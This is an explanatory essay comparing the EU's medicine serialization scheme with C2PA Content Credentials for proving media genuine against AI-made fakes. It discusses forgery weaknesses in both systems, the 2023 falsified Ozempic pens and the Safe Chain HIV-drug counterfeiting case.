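# What drug serialization teaches about authenticating genuine media against AI fakes

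## How medicine packs and media files are each proved genuine

Drug serialization means giving each pack of a medicine a unique number. Since 2019 nearly every prescription pack sold in the European Union has carried one, and pharmacists check it against a database when they dispense the medicine. Makers of cameras, phones and software now similarly attach Content Credentials to photographs, video and sound. These are signed records of where a media file came from and what has happened to it since. Both schemes mark what is genuine at its source and then look for the mark, instead of trying to recognise every fake.

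Detecting a fake means examining the suspect object for flaws, which gets harder each time forgers improve. Authentication relies instead on the honest producer, who knows that the article is genuine and can leave evidence that a forger cannot easily reproduce. How well a fake imitates the original then matters much less. A medicine box with flawless printing still fails the scan if no manufacturer ever issued its number. The method is weak for unmarked articles, because a missing mark may point to a fake or to a genuine article whose maker did not take part. It therefore gets stronger as more genuine goods carry a mark.

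*Content Credentials* (2025), by the US National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom, makes the case for this approach in media. People have always been able to doctor pictures, but generative AI lets almost anyone do it quickly and cheaply, and it can impersonate a person from a few samples, in some cases from one. The agencies describe criminals who pose as company executives or use fraudulent messages to get into an organisation's network. They expect that people will still need to detect fakes, because not everyone who makes synthetic media will admit to it, but they call detection a "cat and mouse game". Better detection also only partly solves the problem of the "liar's dividend", in which a person caught on a genuine recording dismisses it as AI-made because the public knows that convincing fakes exist. This is harder to do when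 the recording carries proof of its origin.

The EU created the medicines scheme to keep a growing number of falsified medicines from reaching patients. EU law defines a falsified medicine as one with a false representation of its identity, source or history. The European Commission's *Trends in the falsification of medicinal products* (2024) distinguishes this from counterfeiting, which infringes a trademark or other intellectual property. A drug that a legitimate company made can therefore still be falsified. The Commission's example is a colon-cancer medicine that thieves stole from hospitals, manipulated and fed back to wholesalers under false credentials. The definition suits media rather well, because a synthetic picture that its maker presents as synthetic deceives nobody but becomes a fake when someone passes it off as a news photograph.

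### From the packing line to the patient

Directive 2011/62/EU of June 2011, usually known as the Falsified Medicines Directive, requires prescription medicines in the EU to bear safety features on their packaging. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2016/161* (2016), which has applied since 9 February 2019, sets out the details. It aims to keep falsified products out of the licensed supply chain, meaning the authorised manufacturers, wholesalers and pharmacies through which medicines may lawfully pass.

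On the packing line, the manufacturer gives each box of prescription tablets a unique identifier. It contains a product code (name, form, strength, pack size), a serial number, the batch number and the expiry date, plus a national reimbursement number where a country requires one. The serial number, which distinguishes the box from all others of the same product, has at most 20 characters and is generated by a randomisation algorithm. The chance of guessing it must be negligible and in any case lower than one in ten thousand. Otherwise a forger could buy one real box and find other valid serial numbers by counting upwards. The manufacturer prints the identifier as a square barcode called a Data Matrix. On all but the smallest boxes it also prints the product code and serial number in ordinary characters, so that a pharmacist can type them in if the barcode will not scan.

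Before the manufacturer releases the box for sale, the company licensed to market the drug must upload the identifier to a repository, the database against which others will check it. Each repository serves one country or a group of countries, and a central hub routes queries between them. The hub stores product data but no serial numbers. The drug industry pays for the system and set up the non-profit bodies that run it. These bodies may admit only users whose identity and role they have verified.

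The manufacturer also fits an anti-tampering device, such as a seal, that shows whether anyone has opened the pack since it left the factory. The seal is needed because the identifier is only a random number on the box, with no physical connection to the tablets. If someone emptied the box and refilled it with chalk, the number would still be valid, and only the broken seal would reveal the swap. The European Commission explains in the Regulation's preamble that the identifier shows that the product comes from the legitimate manufacturer, while the seal shows that the content is authentic. The seal is specified less precisely than the identifier, and in its 2024 report the Commission conceded that the lack of exact requirements for its design, and for how to check it, can make it less effective.

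A wholesaler need not scan a pack that comes directly from the manufacturer or from a distributor the licence holder has appointed by contract. Wholesalers must verify the riskier packs, which are those that customers have returned or that come from any other wholesaler.

The pharmacist inspects the seal and scans the barcode. The pharmacy's software sends the identifier to the national repository, which must respond in under 300 milliseconds for at least 95% of queries. The identifier counts as authentic if the repository holds an active entry with the same product code and serial number. If the repository has no such entry, it passes the query to the hub, which looks for the country where the manufacturer meant to sell the box. If there is a match, the pharmacist can dispense the tablets and decommission the identifier, marking it as used so that the same code cannot pass a later check,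 on this box or on a copy. *New safety features for medicines sold in the EU* (2019), the European Medicines Agency's notice announcing the start of the scheme, compares this to checking the medicine out. A pharmacist who decommissions a box by mistake can reverse it within ten days, on the same premises, if the box has not gone to a patient.

If the check fails, the system raises an alert and logs a potential falsification. Under the Regulation, a pharmacist who has reason to think the pack may not be authentic must withhold it and inform the authorities.

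In this design, called end-to-end verification, the manufacturer records the pack at one end and the pharmacist checks it at the other. For most packs, nobody records the handovers between, so the repositories cannot show where a given box is. The drug companies consulted for the 2024 report would like them to. *EU Pharma Package*, a notice for drug manufacturers, lists Directive 2001/83/EC, the medicines code to which the 2011 Directive added the safety features, among the acts that a new code will repeal. According to *New EU Pharmaceutical Legislation adopted* (2026), from EPTRI, a European network for research on children's medicines, the new Directive enters into force on 23 December 2026 and mostly applies from December 2028. The mechanism seems likely to survive, since the February compromise text of the Council of the EU (2026) kept the identifier, the seal and the repositories. The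 text also let authorities use repository data to watch for shortages.

The United States chose track and trace, which records each change of ownership of a pack along the supply chain. Congress required it in the Drug Supply Chain Security Act, signed on 27 November 2013 according to a 2023 notice from the US drug regulator, the FDA. From 2015, every seller had to give the next buyer transaction records for each manufacturing lot, on paper or electronically, according to the FDA's *What do I need to know about supply chain security requirements*. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Stakeholder Requirements* (2014) lists November 2017 as manufacturers' deadline for putting a product identifier on each package and each uniform case. From November 2023, the Act required electronic records for each package, though the FDA deferred enforcement of some duties.

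An EU scan shows whether a legitimate company issued a pack's number and whether that number has already been used. The American records let an investigator trace who handled a package, but the Act does not require pharmacists to check each package out of a central register when dispensing it.

### From the camera to the viewer

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) produces the standard behind Content Credentials. The coalition formed in 2021 from two earlier projects, one led by Adobe and the other by Microsoft and the BBC. By its own count, more than 300 organisations, institutions and individuals now take part (C2PA, 2025). Participation is voluntary for both device makers and the people who use the devices.

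When a press photographer takes a picture with a camera that supports the standard, the camera first computes a hash, a short string of characters that a fixed formula derives from the image file. The same file always gives the same string, but changing a single pixel gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to build a second file that matches a given hash. People often call a hash a fingerprint, but C2PA reserves that word for a looser measure that also matches near-duplicates.

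Next the camera writes a manifest, a signed record of how a media file was made and changed, which is stored inside the file or linked to it. The manifest has three components: assertions, a claim and a digital signature. The assertions are individual statements about the picture, and two of them are compulsory. One lists actions, such as "created" or "edited", and the other holds the hash, which ties the manifest to this exact file. The claim gathers the assertions together, and the signature covers the claim.

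A digital signature uses a pair of keys, which are very large numbers. The camera keeps the private key secret and uses it to compute the signature from the claim. Anyone can use the public key to confirm that the matching private key produced that signature for that claim, but not to produce new signatures. If someone later changes the manifest, for example its date, the signature no longer matches.

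A valid signature by itself proves only that some key signed the record, and a forger can generate keys too. The signer is identified by a certificate, a digital document in which an issuer, the certificate authority, vouches that a public key belongs to a particular company or product. Web browsers use the same kind of certificate, X.509, to check a website's identity. C2PA certificates also record a security level, which the authority sets after examining how well the product protects its keys and data.

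The picture goes online and a reader opens it in a tool that understands the standard. The tool does roughly this:

1. It computes the hash of the file afresh and compares it with the hash in the manifest. A mismatch means that something has altered the file since signing.
2. It checks the signature with the public key in the certificate.
3. It traces the certificate back to its issuer and looks for that issuer on the trust list, the list of certificate issuers whose signatures a checking tool accepts.
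4. It looks for signs that the certificate had expired or that the issuer had revoked it, that is, declared it no longer valid, before the camera signed.

If all these checks pass, the tool shows the manifest's contents and the signer's name. According to C2PA, this establishes that the record is well-formed, that nobody has tampered with it, that it belongs to this file and that a known issuer vouches for the signer. It does not establish whether the statements in the record are true.

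C2PA has its own trust list. It decided against using the one browser makers maintain for websites because it considers vouching for the origin of media a different problem. To join the list, a certificate authority must now go through a public conformance programme, which requires it to sign a legal agreement, follow C2PA's certificate policy and supply evidence that it does.

The fourth step depends on time, because a manifest without a trusted time-stamp becomes invalid when its certificate expires. A camera with an internet connection can fetch a time-stamp as it signs. For a camera without a connection, a program can add the time-stamp later, as long as the certificate is still current. Medicine packs have a similar problem, which the Regulation solves more simply by requiring each code to stay unique until a year after the pack's expiry date or five years after its release, whichever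 is longer.

Pictures may also be edited after capture, whereas sealed boxes should stay unchanged. When an editor crops the photograph in software that supports the standard, the program writes a new manifest that lists the earlier version as an "ingredient." A manifest therefore resembles the American transaction record more than the European code, because it gains information at each stage and travels with the file.

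A file's recorded history is easy to lose, because social media platforms often resize or recompress uploads and the manifest can disappear in the process. C2PA's answer is soft binding, which links a file to its manifest through a watermark or fingerprint meant to survive copying and compression. A tool can use this link to find a copy of the manifest in a manifest repository. Unlike an EU medicines repository, which is itself the record, a manifest repository is used to recover a lost one. Manifest repositories are also optional, and separate operators run them under their own policies.

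Makers of AI tools also use the C2PA standard. An image generator can sign its output just as a camera does, with a manifest that labels the picture as AI-made. The standard also allows the prompt to be included as an ingredient. According to the NSA and its partners, the coalition's steering committee in January 2025 included Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI alongside Sony and the BBC. A valid credential guarantees the record but not that the picture shows a real scene, so the viewer still has to read whether the record describes a camera or a generator. Medicine has no parallel, since no repository holds entries for packs whose makers declare them imitations. Such labels help with detection only when a generator's maker cooperates, and a determined deceiver can pick a generator that adds no label.

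### Which parts correspond

The two schemes differ most in how they check an item. A pharmacist's scan looks up the number on the box in a repository, and the pharmacist can't tell whether the pack is genuine until the repository returns the number's status. A media check is mostly a calculation on the file itself, and the tool needs little from outside except a list of trusted issuers, which it can store and use offline. This avoids having to register every photograph, but it also leaves no record of each file's status, so a file can't be marked as used, which matters a good deal once copies circulate.

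A forger therefore needs a number that is active in the repository to pass off a fake pack. Passing off a fake photograph as a camera original takes either a private key whose certificate leads back to the trust list or a way to get a trusted camera to sign the fake.

The authority behind the mark also differs. Governments license and inspect drug companies, while an industry coalition with no government powers decides which certificate issuers go on the media trust list. For these reasons, most of the pairs below are approximate.

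| Medicines (EU) | Media (C2PA) | How well they match |
|---|---|---|
| Unique identifier | Manifest | Approximate. The identifier singles out a pack; the manifest also makes statements about the file's history. |
| Anti-tampering device | Hash in the manifest | Close in purpose. Each reveals a change since the source let go of the item. |
| Repository | Trust list | Approximate. The repository lists every pack; the trust list names only certificate issuers. |
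| Licensed drug company | Holder of a signing certificate | Approximate. The state approves the first, a certificate authority the second. |
| Pharmacist | Viewer or platform | Approximate. The law obliges the pharmacist to check; viewers and platforms choose. |
| Decommissioning | None | No match. Revocation withdraws a certificate, never a single file. |

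## Copies and edits: what a serial number and a signature can detect

Anyone with a decent printer can copy the barcode on a medicine pack, and the copy scans exactly as the original does. ABDA, the federation of German pharmacists' associations, acknowledges this in *securPharm* (2024), a guide for pharmacists, and explains why it still expects the scheme to work. A forger can't easily guess a number that a manufacturer has issued, each number is valid for only one sale, and the forger has to imitate the manufacturer's seal as well as the code. How well each safeguard works depends on what the forger does, so it helps to follow 1,000 fake packs through the system.

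### A thousand fake packs

A forger may instead invent serial numbers. The European Commission requires the chance of guessing a number to be below one in ten thousand, which most naturally means that fewer than one in 10,000 possible numbers may be in use. A company with a million packs of one product on the market therefore needs more than ten billion possible numbers, which takes eleven random digits. This is easy to meet, since the Regulation allows 20 characters, including letters.

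If each invented number has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being valid, which is the Regulation's limit, 1,000 of them would contain 0.1 valid ones on average. The chance that at least one fake passes is 1 − (1 − 0.0001)^1,000, or about 9.5%. Otherwise, all 1,000 raise alerts. A forger with 100,000 packs would get about ten past the pharmacists and set off about 99,990 alerts. That limit seems generous for a medicine, but the Regulation also requires the chance to be "negligible", which longer numbers achieve. With a million packs in circulation and 13 random digits, the chance that any of the 1,000 fakes passes falls to about one in 10,000. The forger also can't easily test numbers beforehand, because only verified users may query a repository, and in Germany, according to ABDA, the system stores every query.

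A forger can get around all of this by copying a genuine number. Suppose the forger puts the code from one real box on 1,000 fakes. If a pharmacist has already dispensed the real box, the number is inactive and every fake raises an alert. The forger does better with a code from a box that is still on its way to a patient, because then 1,001 boxes share one active number. The first one a pharmacist dispenses passes, the pharmacist decommissions the number, and the other 1,000 raise alerts. If the boxes reach the counter in random order, the chance that the real one comes first is 1 in 1,001. So one patient almost certainly goes home with a fake, and another patient's pharmacist has to refuse the genuine box.

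This seemingly perverse result occurs because the repository can check only the status of a number, and a scan of either box sends it the same characters. Only a person with the boxes in hand can tell which is real, by checking the seal, the printing or the contents.

| Codes on the 1,000 fakes | What passes at the pharmacy | What raises an alert |
|---|---|---|
| Invented | Most likely nothing | All 1,000 fakes |
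| One number, copied from a box already dispensed | Nothing | All 1,000 fakes |
| One number, copied from an unsold box | One box, almost certainly a fake | The other 999 fakes and the genuine box |
| 1,000 numbers, copied from 1,000 unsold boxes | The first box of each pair | The second box of each pair, genuine or fake |

The last row shows the forger's best outcome, which requires access to 1,000 genuine unsold boxes. ABDA considers this extremely unlikely, though not impossible. It adds that copying always comes to light, even if only afterwards, which puts the forger at further risk. That is true as long as somebody eventually scans both the genuine box and its copy.

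Copies are harder to detect before they reach a pharmacy. Wholesalers mostly verify packs without decommissioning them, and the Regulation allows repeated verification of an active number because a genuine pack may pass through several warehouses. A wholesaler who scanned the 1,000 copies one after another would get 1,000 positive answers, provided nobody had yet dispensed the original. The Regulation requires an alert only when a verification fails, so a careless wholesaler who missed the repeated number would ship all the copies. Hospitals may decommission a medicine at any time while they hold it, as long as they don't sell it on before it reaches the patient. Decommissioning it early shortens the period in which a copy could be decommissioned before the original.

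That leaves the seal, which can show that a box has been refilled but not necessarily that it is counterfeit. A forger who prints the whole carton also fits a new, intact seal. The pharmacist would have to notice that the seal is the wrong kind, which is hard when the rules leave its design so open.

### The falsified Ozempic pens of 2023

Ozempic is Novo Nordisk's injection pen containing semaglutide, a drug for type 2 diabetes. Many people also use it to lose weight, and by 2023 demand exceeded supply. On 18 October 2023 the UK's medicines regulator, the MHRA, confirmed that two British wholesalers had received pens falsely labelled as Ozempic. According to its *Falsified Ozempic (semaglutide) pens identified at two wholesalers in the UK* (2023), the pens had come from legitimate suppliers in Austria and Germany, and none had reached UK patients. The Independent reported that they went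 from Austria to Germany and then to Britain. According to PTA in Love's *Ozempic-Fälschung*, an article for German pharmacy staff, one consignment of 199 packs went from an Austrian wholesaler in early September to a British dealer, which recognised them as fakes.

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) reported that the falsified Ozempic pens had batch numbers, barcodes and serial numbers from genuine packs. When people scanned the packs, the system showed the serial numbers as inactive, which alerted them to a possible falsification. ANSM, the French regulator, described the codes as already inactive or decommissioned in *L'EMA alerte sur la circulation de stylos Ozempic falsifiés* (2023).

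It is less clear how many boxes shared each number. In a later article in PTA in Love, the German regulator BfArM refers to one falsified serial number, in batch MP5E511, and to one known barcode. This suggests that a single copied number appeared on many boxes, roughly as in the third or second row of the table.

According to a World Health Organization alert republished by Lebanon's Ministry of Public Health, the combination of batch and serial number on a fake found in the United States matched nothing in Novo Nordisk's manufacturing records, so checking those records was enough to expose it. Batch MP5E511 was real, so a check of the batch number would have found nothing wrong, and the status of the individual serial number was needed to raise the alarm.

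If the codes were already inactive, a wholesaler who followed the rules would have found out before the boxes left for Britain. Wholesalers normally have to scan packs they buy from other wholesalers, and the Regulation also requires them to verify and decommission packs before sending them out of the EU. An exemption for Britain was then in force, but it covered only packs labelled for the UK market, and these had German labels. The German and Austrian regulators later declared the wholesalers concerned non-compliant with good distribution practice. EMA said they had failed to follow required procedures, including security measures, but did not specify which checks they had missed.

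The cartons were little help in spotting the fakes. BASG, the Austrian regulator, warned that people would find it difficult or impossible to tell the false ones from the real ones by eye. The Independent described the packaging as genuine, while PTA in Love supposed that the forgers had made the carton themselves. If the boxes were genuine, someone must have opened and reclosed them. EMA and ANSM published the inactive codes and the look of the pens as clues, but did not mention the seal.

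The pens were much easier to spot. They were dark blue where real ones are light blue, with a clear window where Ozempic has a grey surround, and their needles were four millimetres long instead of six. The dose ring moved outwards when turned, which it doesn't on a real Ozempic pen, and according to a safety letter from BASG (2023), the scale ran from 0 to 80 instead of showing Ozempic's few fixed doses. Chemists at a state laboratory in Karlsruhe then identified the contents by separating the ingredients, measuring their exact masses, and using nuclear magnetic resonance, which identifies molecules by how their atoms respond in a magnetic field. According to CVUA Karlsruhe's *Ozempic®*, the pens contained insulin glulisine, a fast-acting insulin, instead of semaglutide. They also contained two additives of the insulin pen Apidra SoloStar and lacked two additives of Ozempic, so somebody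 had apparently relabelled insulin pens.

For a person without diabetes, an unexpected dose of insulin can be life-threatening. Several people in Austria went to hospital with symptoms of low blood sugar, and PTA in Love reported a seizure in one patient. According to BASG's *Warning of counterfeit Ozempic®* (2023), investigators believed the affected batch came from a physician, who had probably obtained it outside a pharmacy. EMA had found no evidence that legal pharmacies dispensed any fakes, and the body that runs the verification system confirmed this for retail pharmacies. But the BASG letter, dated November, lists pharmacies among the places involved, so they may have been slightly more involved than the October statements suggested.

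It is unclear how much the serial numbers helped detect the fakes. EMA put the scans first, whereas CVUA Karlsruhe wrote that the pens' appearance had attracted attention. In October the authorities asked German pharmacies to open every box and look at the pen. This was a return to visual checks, and it meant breaking the seal that was supposed to reassure the patient. BfArM withdrew the advice in 2024. No new fakes had appeared, and any attempt to dispense the known code again would immediately set off an alarm.

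### Every copy of a file is valid

If a forger tries the same thing with pictures, attaching the manifest from one genuine press photograph to 1,000 AI-made images, all 1,000 fail verification because the manifest contains the photograph's hash and the images produce different hashes. The photograph itself still passes wherever it turns up, so no honest owner is refused. The Ozempic forgers got as far as they did because nothing connects the number on a carton to the liquid in the pen. The media scheme is clearly stronger on this point because the hash connects the manifest to the image.

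Suppose someone makes 1,000 exact copies of the press photograph. All of them pass, because they are identical to the original in every bit and no check can tell them apart. A photo agency that sells a picture to a hundred newspapers wants every copy to pass. Marking the file as used after its first viewing would make it useless, so the lack of any counterpart to decommissioning is not a flaw to fix in a later version of the standard.

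A signature can't detect a genuine photograph posted with a false caption. Someone can take a photograph of a flood from six years ago and post it as a picture of today's flood. The file is unaltered, the signature is valid and the camera's record is true, but the signature doesn't cover the caption. A medicine pack is protected against this kind of reuse because the pharmacist retires its number and the manufacturer prints an expiry date on it, whereas a photograph can be reused indefinitely.

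The signed record can still help a reader who opens it. According to C2PA, a trusted time-stamp establishes that this exact file and its manifest existed at a given moment, so a picture with a time-stamp from 2020 cannot show an event from 2026. A recent picture passed off as old is harder to detect. Its time-stamp may well be recent, but a truly old picture may have a recent one too, because the standard lets people add time-stamps long after capture. The reader then depends on the date that the signer recorded.

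*Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft study, treats this as one of three ways of misleading the public. In its scenario the camera wrote only ordinary, unsigned metadata, and an attacker changed the date, for example to present a past catastrophe as unfolding now. A tool that displays any metadata it finds repeats the false date. The study's remedy is a tool that displays only signed information, which here means showing no date. That is better than showing a wrong one, but the reader still doesn't learn that the picture is old. Readers can still check an unsigned picture, or one whose manifest a platform has removed, by older methods such as searching for earlier appearances of the image.

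### Cropping a picture and repackaging a medicine

C2PA points out that the resized or recompressed copies on social media may look no different to a viewer. These copies still fail the hash check, as a doctored photograph does. A broken seal on a medicine pack is much stronger evidence of tampering, because hardly anyone has a legitimate reason to open a sealed box between the factory and the pharmacy, so the pharmacist can refuse it. Rejecting every picture that fails a hash check would exclude many genuine ones.

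For this reason the standard lets people record edits instead of forbidding them. Suppose a camera signs a photograph of a demonstration, a picture editor crops it, and a designer places the crop in a montage with two other images. The editor's program cites the camera's manifest as the "parent", or direct predecessor. The designer's program cites the cropped picture and the other two images as "components", or parts of a larger file. Each program checks the manifest of every file it brings in and records the result in the new manifest. A reader of the montage can follow the citations back to the camera.

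The reader can check less with each editing step. They can confirm that the montage hasn't changed since the designer finished it, because it matches the hash in the newest manifest. The hash in the camera's manifest refers to the full photograph, which the reader usually doesn't have. The reader therefore has to trust the cropping software's record that the photograph was intact when it was imported and that the crop came from it. That record could be false if the software was badly secured or designed to deceive.

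The chain can also have gaps. C2PA acknowledges that people may edit a file in ways that drop its record, and that someone may later attach a new manifest. In its view, the file can still be trusted based on its latest signer. That is reasonable if the signer is a news agency that has checked the picture, but much less so if it is a program that signs whatever its user opens.

Medicines have a close relative of the picture editor in the parallel importer, a trader who buys a medicine in an EU country where it is cheap and sells it in one where it costs more. Patients need the box and leaflet in their own language, so the importer has to relabel or repack the medicine, which means covering or removing the original safety features. Under the Commission's Regulation the work goes like this:

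1. The importer checks that the seal is intact and that the identifier is authentic.
2. If the importer is going to replace the identifier, it decommissions the old one.
3. It puts a new identifier on the pack, which must follow the coding rules of the country of sale so that pharmacists there can verify it.
4. It uploads the new identifier, as a manufacturer would.
5. It tells the central hub which batches and identifiers it has replaced and with which new ones, and the hub links the two sets.

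ABDA explains that parallel imports in Germany have a German code and that the importer takes on the role of the pharmaceutical company. This is much like what the editing software does, in that someone other than the maker checks the old mark, issues a new one in their own name and leaves a link to what came before.

The link between a repackaged medicine and its original is weaker than the link between an edited file and its source. The hub connects batches, so an investigator can find out which original packs went into a repackaged batch but not, from this record alone, which one became a given box, whereas a manifest cites one particular file. A pharmacist who scans the new box learns only that its number is active, while anyone who opens a manifest can read the earlier history. However, repackaging limits copies in a way that editing cannot. The importer retires one old number for every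 new one it issues, so one genuine pack can never become two, while an editor can turn one photograph into fifty correctly signed versions and the original remains valid.

The larger difference between a parallel importer and an editor is what each is allowed to change. The importer may replace the carton but must leave the tablets alone, while the editor works on the contents. Some edits are trivial, such as slightly adjusting the brightness, and others reverse what a picture shows, such as removing a person. A manifest can list both. Young and colleagues note that many people want tools to separate the two kinds, but that this is difficult in practice, partly because phone software now applies AI touch-ups that users may not know about.

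### Watermarks and fingerprints

Everything so far depends on the manifest still being attached, and online it often isn't. Soft binding can then recover it through a watermark or a fingerprint. C2PA calls a manifest with this kind of backup a "durable" Content Credential.

An invisible watermark stores an identifier in the picture or sound itself. A program called an encoder shifts many values by amounts too small for people to notice, in a pattern that represents the identifier. A decoder later reads the identifier, even after compression or resizing, and uses it to request the stored manifest from a repository. The repository needs to keep only the manifest. Since the watermark changes the file, the manifest must record that change as well.

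A program computes a fingerprint from a file's content without adding anything to the file. It typically uses a small, coarse version of the image, so slight changes still give the same or nearly the same fingerprint. To identify a copy, a program searches stored fingerprints for ones similar to the copy's, so the original's must already be stored. Because the match is approximate, C2PA recommends that a person review any manifest found this way.

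Watermarks and fingerprints are both less dependable than a hash. According to Young and colleagues, watermark decoding is probabilistic, so a decoder will sometimes miss a watermark or report one that isn't there. They cite research in which people removed watermarks almost completely with very little loss of quality. If the decoder is open to everyone, attackers can also query it repeatedly to learn how the watermark works. Fingerprints can collide, meaning two different pictures produce the same value, and an attacker can cause collisions on purpose. Fingerprints also work poorly when only part of one picture reappears in another, and they cost more to run because human reviewers need at least a thumbnail of each original to compare.

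A forger can also move a watermark from one picture to another, which Young and colleagues call difficult but not impossible. The decoder then reads a valid identifier that belongs to a different picture, much as counterfeit Ozempic carried genuine codes. The hash in the recovered manifest won't match the forged picture, but it won't match a legitimate, recompressed copy of the original either. A watermark that survives copying and compression can therefore also survive on pictures it was never meant to certify, and the tool needs further evidence to tell a forgery from a legitimate copy.

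### Sixty possible results

Young and colleagues asked how much certainty a tool could get by combining all three methods. Microsoft helped found C2PA, so it has an interest in the answer, but the report is fairly blunt about the weaknesses. In a theoretical analysis, the team assumed that a company creates and signs the media online, in a well-protected data centre, and applies a manifest, a watermark and a fingerprint to each item. Three databases hold the manifests, watermark identifiers and fingerprints, and each watermark or fingerprint entry points to the right manifest.

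Then they listed what a checking tool might find after various attacks and errors. The manifest has three possible states: present with a matching hash, present with a hash that doesn't match, or absent. The watermark has five. The tool may read it and find a stored manifest that matches the file, read it and find one that doesn't match, read it and find no manifest in the database, fail to get access to the decoder, or detect no watermark. The fingerprint has five similar states. Multiplied out, this gives 75 combinations, of which the study lists 60 and grades each for confidence. Counted from that list, the grades come out like this:

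| Confidence | Combinations | What the tool has found |
|---|---|---|
| High | 20 | The file matches a signed manifest exactly. In 16 cases the manifest is attached, and in 4 the watermark leads to it |
| Low | 10 | The watermark leads to a stored manifest, but the hash doesn't match |
| Lowest | 18 | The watermark leads to no manifest, and only the fingerprint finds an entry |
| Cannot be asserted | 12 | Neither watermark nor fingerprint leads anywhere, and any attached manifest fails its hash check |

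The 60 combinations are not equally likely, so 20 out of 60 doesn't mean that a third of checks succeed. Young and colleagues expect most files to get no result until more people use the standard. They also describe their list as illustrative, not exhaustive.

The tool reports high confidence only when it finds an exact hash match. If the attached manifest matches the file, the tool doesn't need to check the watermark or the fingerprint, so 16 combinations share the same verdict. In the four watermark cases, the manifest is missing or someone has replaced it with a false one, but the picture data is unchanged. The watermark then lets the tool restore the true record and ignore any substitute.

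Soft binding exists largely for files that platforms have recompressed, which no longer match their hashes. In the study's grading, such a file gets low confidence even when the tool has found the right manifest, because a small alteration can change a picture's meaning without changing its fingerprint. Young and colleagues recommend that public tools consider showing only high-confidence results and that companies keep the rest for forensic investigators. Under that policy, the public would see nothing for many ordinary copies on social media, unless the platform itself checked the manifest on upload and signed the new version.

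The study rates a result as high when a watermark leads to a stored manifest and the hash matches the file. If a fingerprint leads to the manifest instead, the same hash match gets the lowest rating, a "possible match" that a person should review, on the grounds that fingerprints are coarse. This is puzzling, because an exact hash match identifies the file no matter how the tool found the manifest. Suspicion makes sense if the tool also searched for the watermark and found none, since an exact copy ought to contain it. The low rating is harder to understand if the tool just had no access to the watermark decoder.

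The grading also depends on its assumption about online signing. According to the paper, high confidence is not feasible for a conventional camera without a connection, because its owner can tamper with the software that writes the manifest. The grading therefore fits an AI image service better than a reporter's camera.

Young and colleagues describe "reversal" attacks, which make synthetic media look authentic or authentic media look synthetic. Making synthetic media look authentic usually requires a signer that certifies something false. Making authentic media look synthetic can be done without any false statement. If someone uses an AI tool to make one insignificant change to a genuine photograph, the new manifest truthfully records that AI modified the picture. A website that reduces this record to a label such as "AI-generated" or "AI-modified" then gives readers a reason to dismiss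 a real event. Visible AI marks allow a cruder version of this attack, since anyone can paste one on. Microsoft's *Media Authenticity Methods in Practice*, a summary of the study, adds that such marks may also discourage people from consulting the signed record.

The patient whose genuine box the pharmacist refuses is in a similar position to the photographer. Both have the real thing, and the check counts against them because of what somebody else did. The photographer's case is easier to repair, because the evidence is in the manifest. Young and colleagues want tools to show which region of the picture someone edited and, where possible, a thumbnail of the version before the edit, so that a viewer can see that the change was in a corner of the sky and not in the crowd. They also want platforms to let users download the full manifest. They leave to later research whether ordinary viewers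 would look at this information and draw the right conclusion from it.

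## When a trusted source vouches for something false

Drug serialization and media authentication both have some defence against outsiders who copy a code or alter a file. But when something false comes from a trusted source, such as a licensed wholesaler or a camera with a certificate, it can pass every check, because the checks mostly establish who vouched for it.

### Origin, integrity and truth

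Someone who sees a valid mark may conclude that the article came from the named source, that nobody has altered it since, and that its label or record is true. These are separate claims, and one can be true while another is false.

Suppose a criminal buys an empty bottle of an HIV drug from a patient, fills it with cheaper pills and reseals it. The bottle and its serial number come from the drug company but the pills don't, so the label is now false, and checking the number won't reveal the swap. At least a chemist can detect it by testing a pill.

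Suppose a photographer pays two actors to fight beside a burning car and takes their picture with a camera that signs its files. Nobody has changed the file, and its record is true, since it shows only that this camera took this picture at this time. The deception happens when someone presents the fight as a riot. No test of the file can expose the deception, so a reader has to find out about the scene from witnesses or other people's footage.

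A person can also photograph an AI-generated picture displayed on a monitor. The camera correctly records that it took the photograph, and the viewer's only mistake is thinking that the camera was pointed at a real scene.

| Case | Came from the named source? | Unaltered since? | Is the label or record true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refilled genuine bottle | The bottle did, the pills did not | No, though the number still looks right | No |
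| Staged scene | Yes | Yes | Yes, but a caption may be false |
| Signed photograph of a screen | Yes | Yes | Yes, but viewers will probably misread the picture |

*Lessons learnt from the C2PA debacle*, a heise online column, argues that people overrate the trick of photographing a screen. Credentials are supposed to record who took a picture, where and when. If an unknown person in a village photographs a portrait of the US president on a monitor and publishes it, few people will believe it, but a well-known agency photographer outside the White House is credible. Some cameras also store depth data from autofocus, which should make a flat screen stand out.

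This argument works only if the record contains the photographer and the place, and often it doesn't have to. C2PA says that since version 2.0 of its standard, the signer in its trust model is a product and no longer a person or an organisation. A photographer can choose to add a statement of identity, but C2PA doesn't define how to express it. In its basic form, then, a valid credential identifies the camera or program that signed the file, which is much narrower than what most people would expect "origin" to mean.

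IPTC, the news industry's standards body, keeps a Verified News Publisher List, which ties each certificate to a named organisation. A reader who finds a broadcaster's signature on a staged picture knows whom to blame, and the broadcaster has a reputation to lose. A signature that names only a camera model doesn't identify anyone whose reputation depends on how the camera is used.

### How Safe Chain sold second-hand HIV drugs

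The best-documented case of a trusted seller vouching for false goods comes from the American HIV-drug market. Gilead Sciences, which makes several of the main HIV medicines, sued sellers in a New York federal court in 2021, and the case became public in January 2022. According to Partnership for Safe Medicines' *Fake HIV medication has made its way to U.S. pharmacies—and patients*, Gilead accused 140 companies and individuals in 13 states of selling 85,247 counterfeit bottles worth more than $250 million. Gilead Sciences' *Second Amended Complaint* (2022) lists defendants including Safe Chain Solutions, a Maryland wholesaler; its owners, Patrick and Charles Boyd and Adam Brosius; and a supplier named Peter Khaim.

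Each bottle of an American prescription drug travels with a pedigree, a record of every sale back to the manufacturer. Buyers use it to confirm that a drug is authentic and came through licensed companies. *Memorandum Decision and Order* (Donnelly, 2023), the judge's opinion in the case, gives Gilead's account of how the ring got round this check. Collectors bought bottles, some full and some empty, from homeless or drug-addicted patients. They cleaned off the patients' labels, replaced missing caps with counterfeit ones and made up pedigrees that began with an authorised distributor. Shell companies posing as wholesalers bought the bottles and sold them to established, licensed distributors that already had pharmacy customers. When one shell company attracted attention, it closed and another took its place. A pharmacist who bought from the distributors was dealing with a legitimate company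 and had a pedigree that looked genuine.

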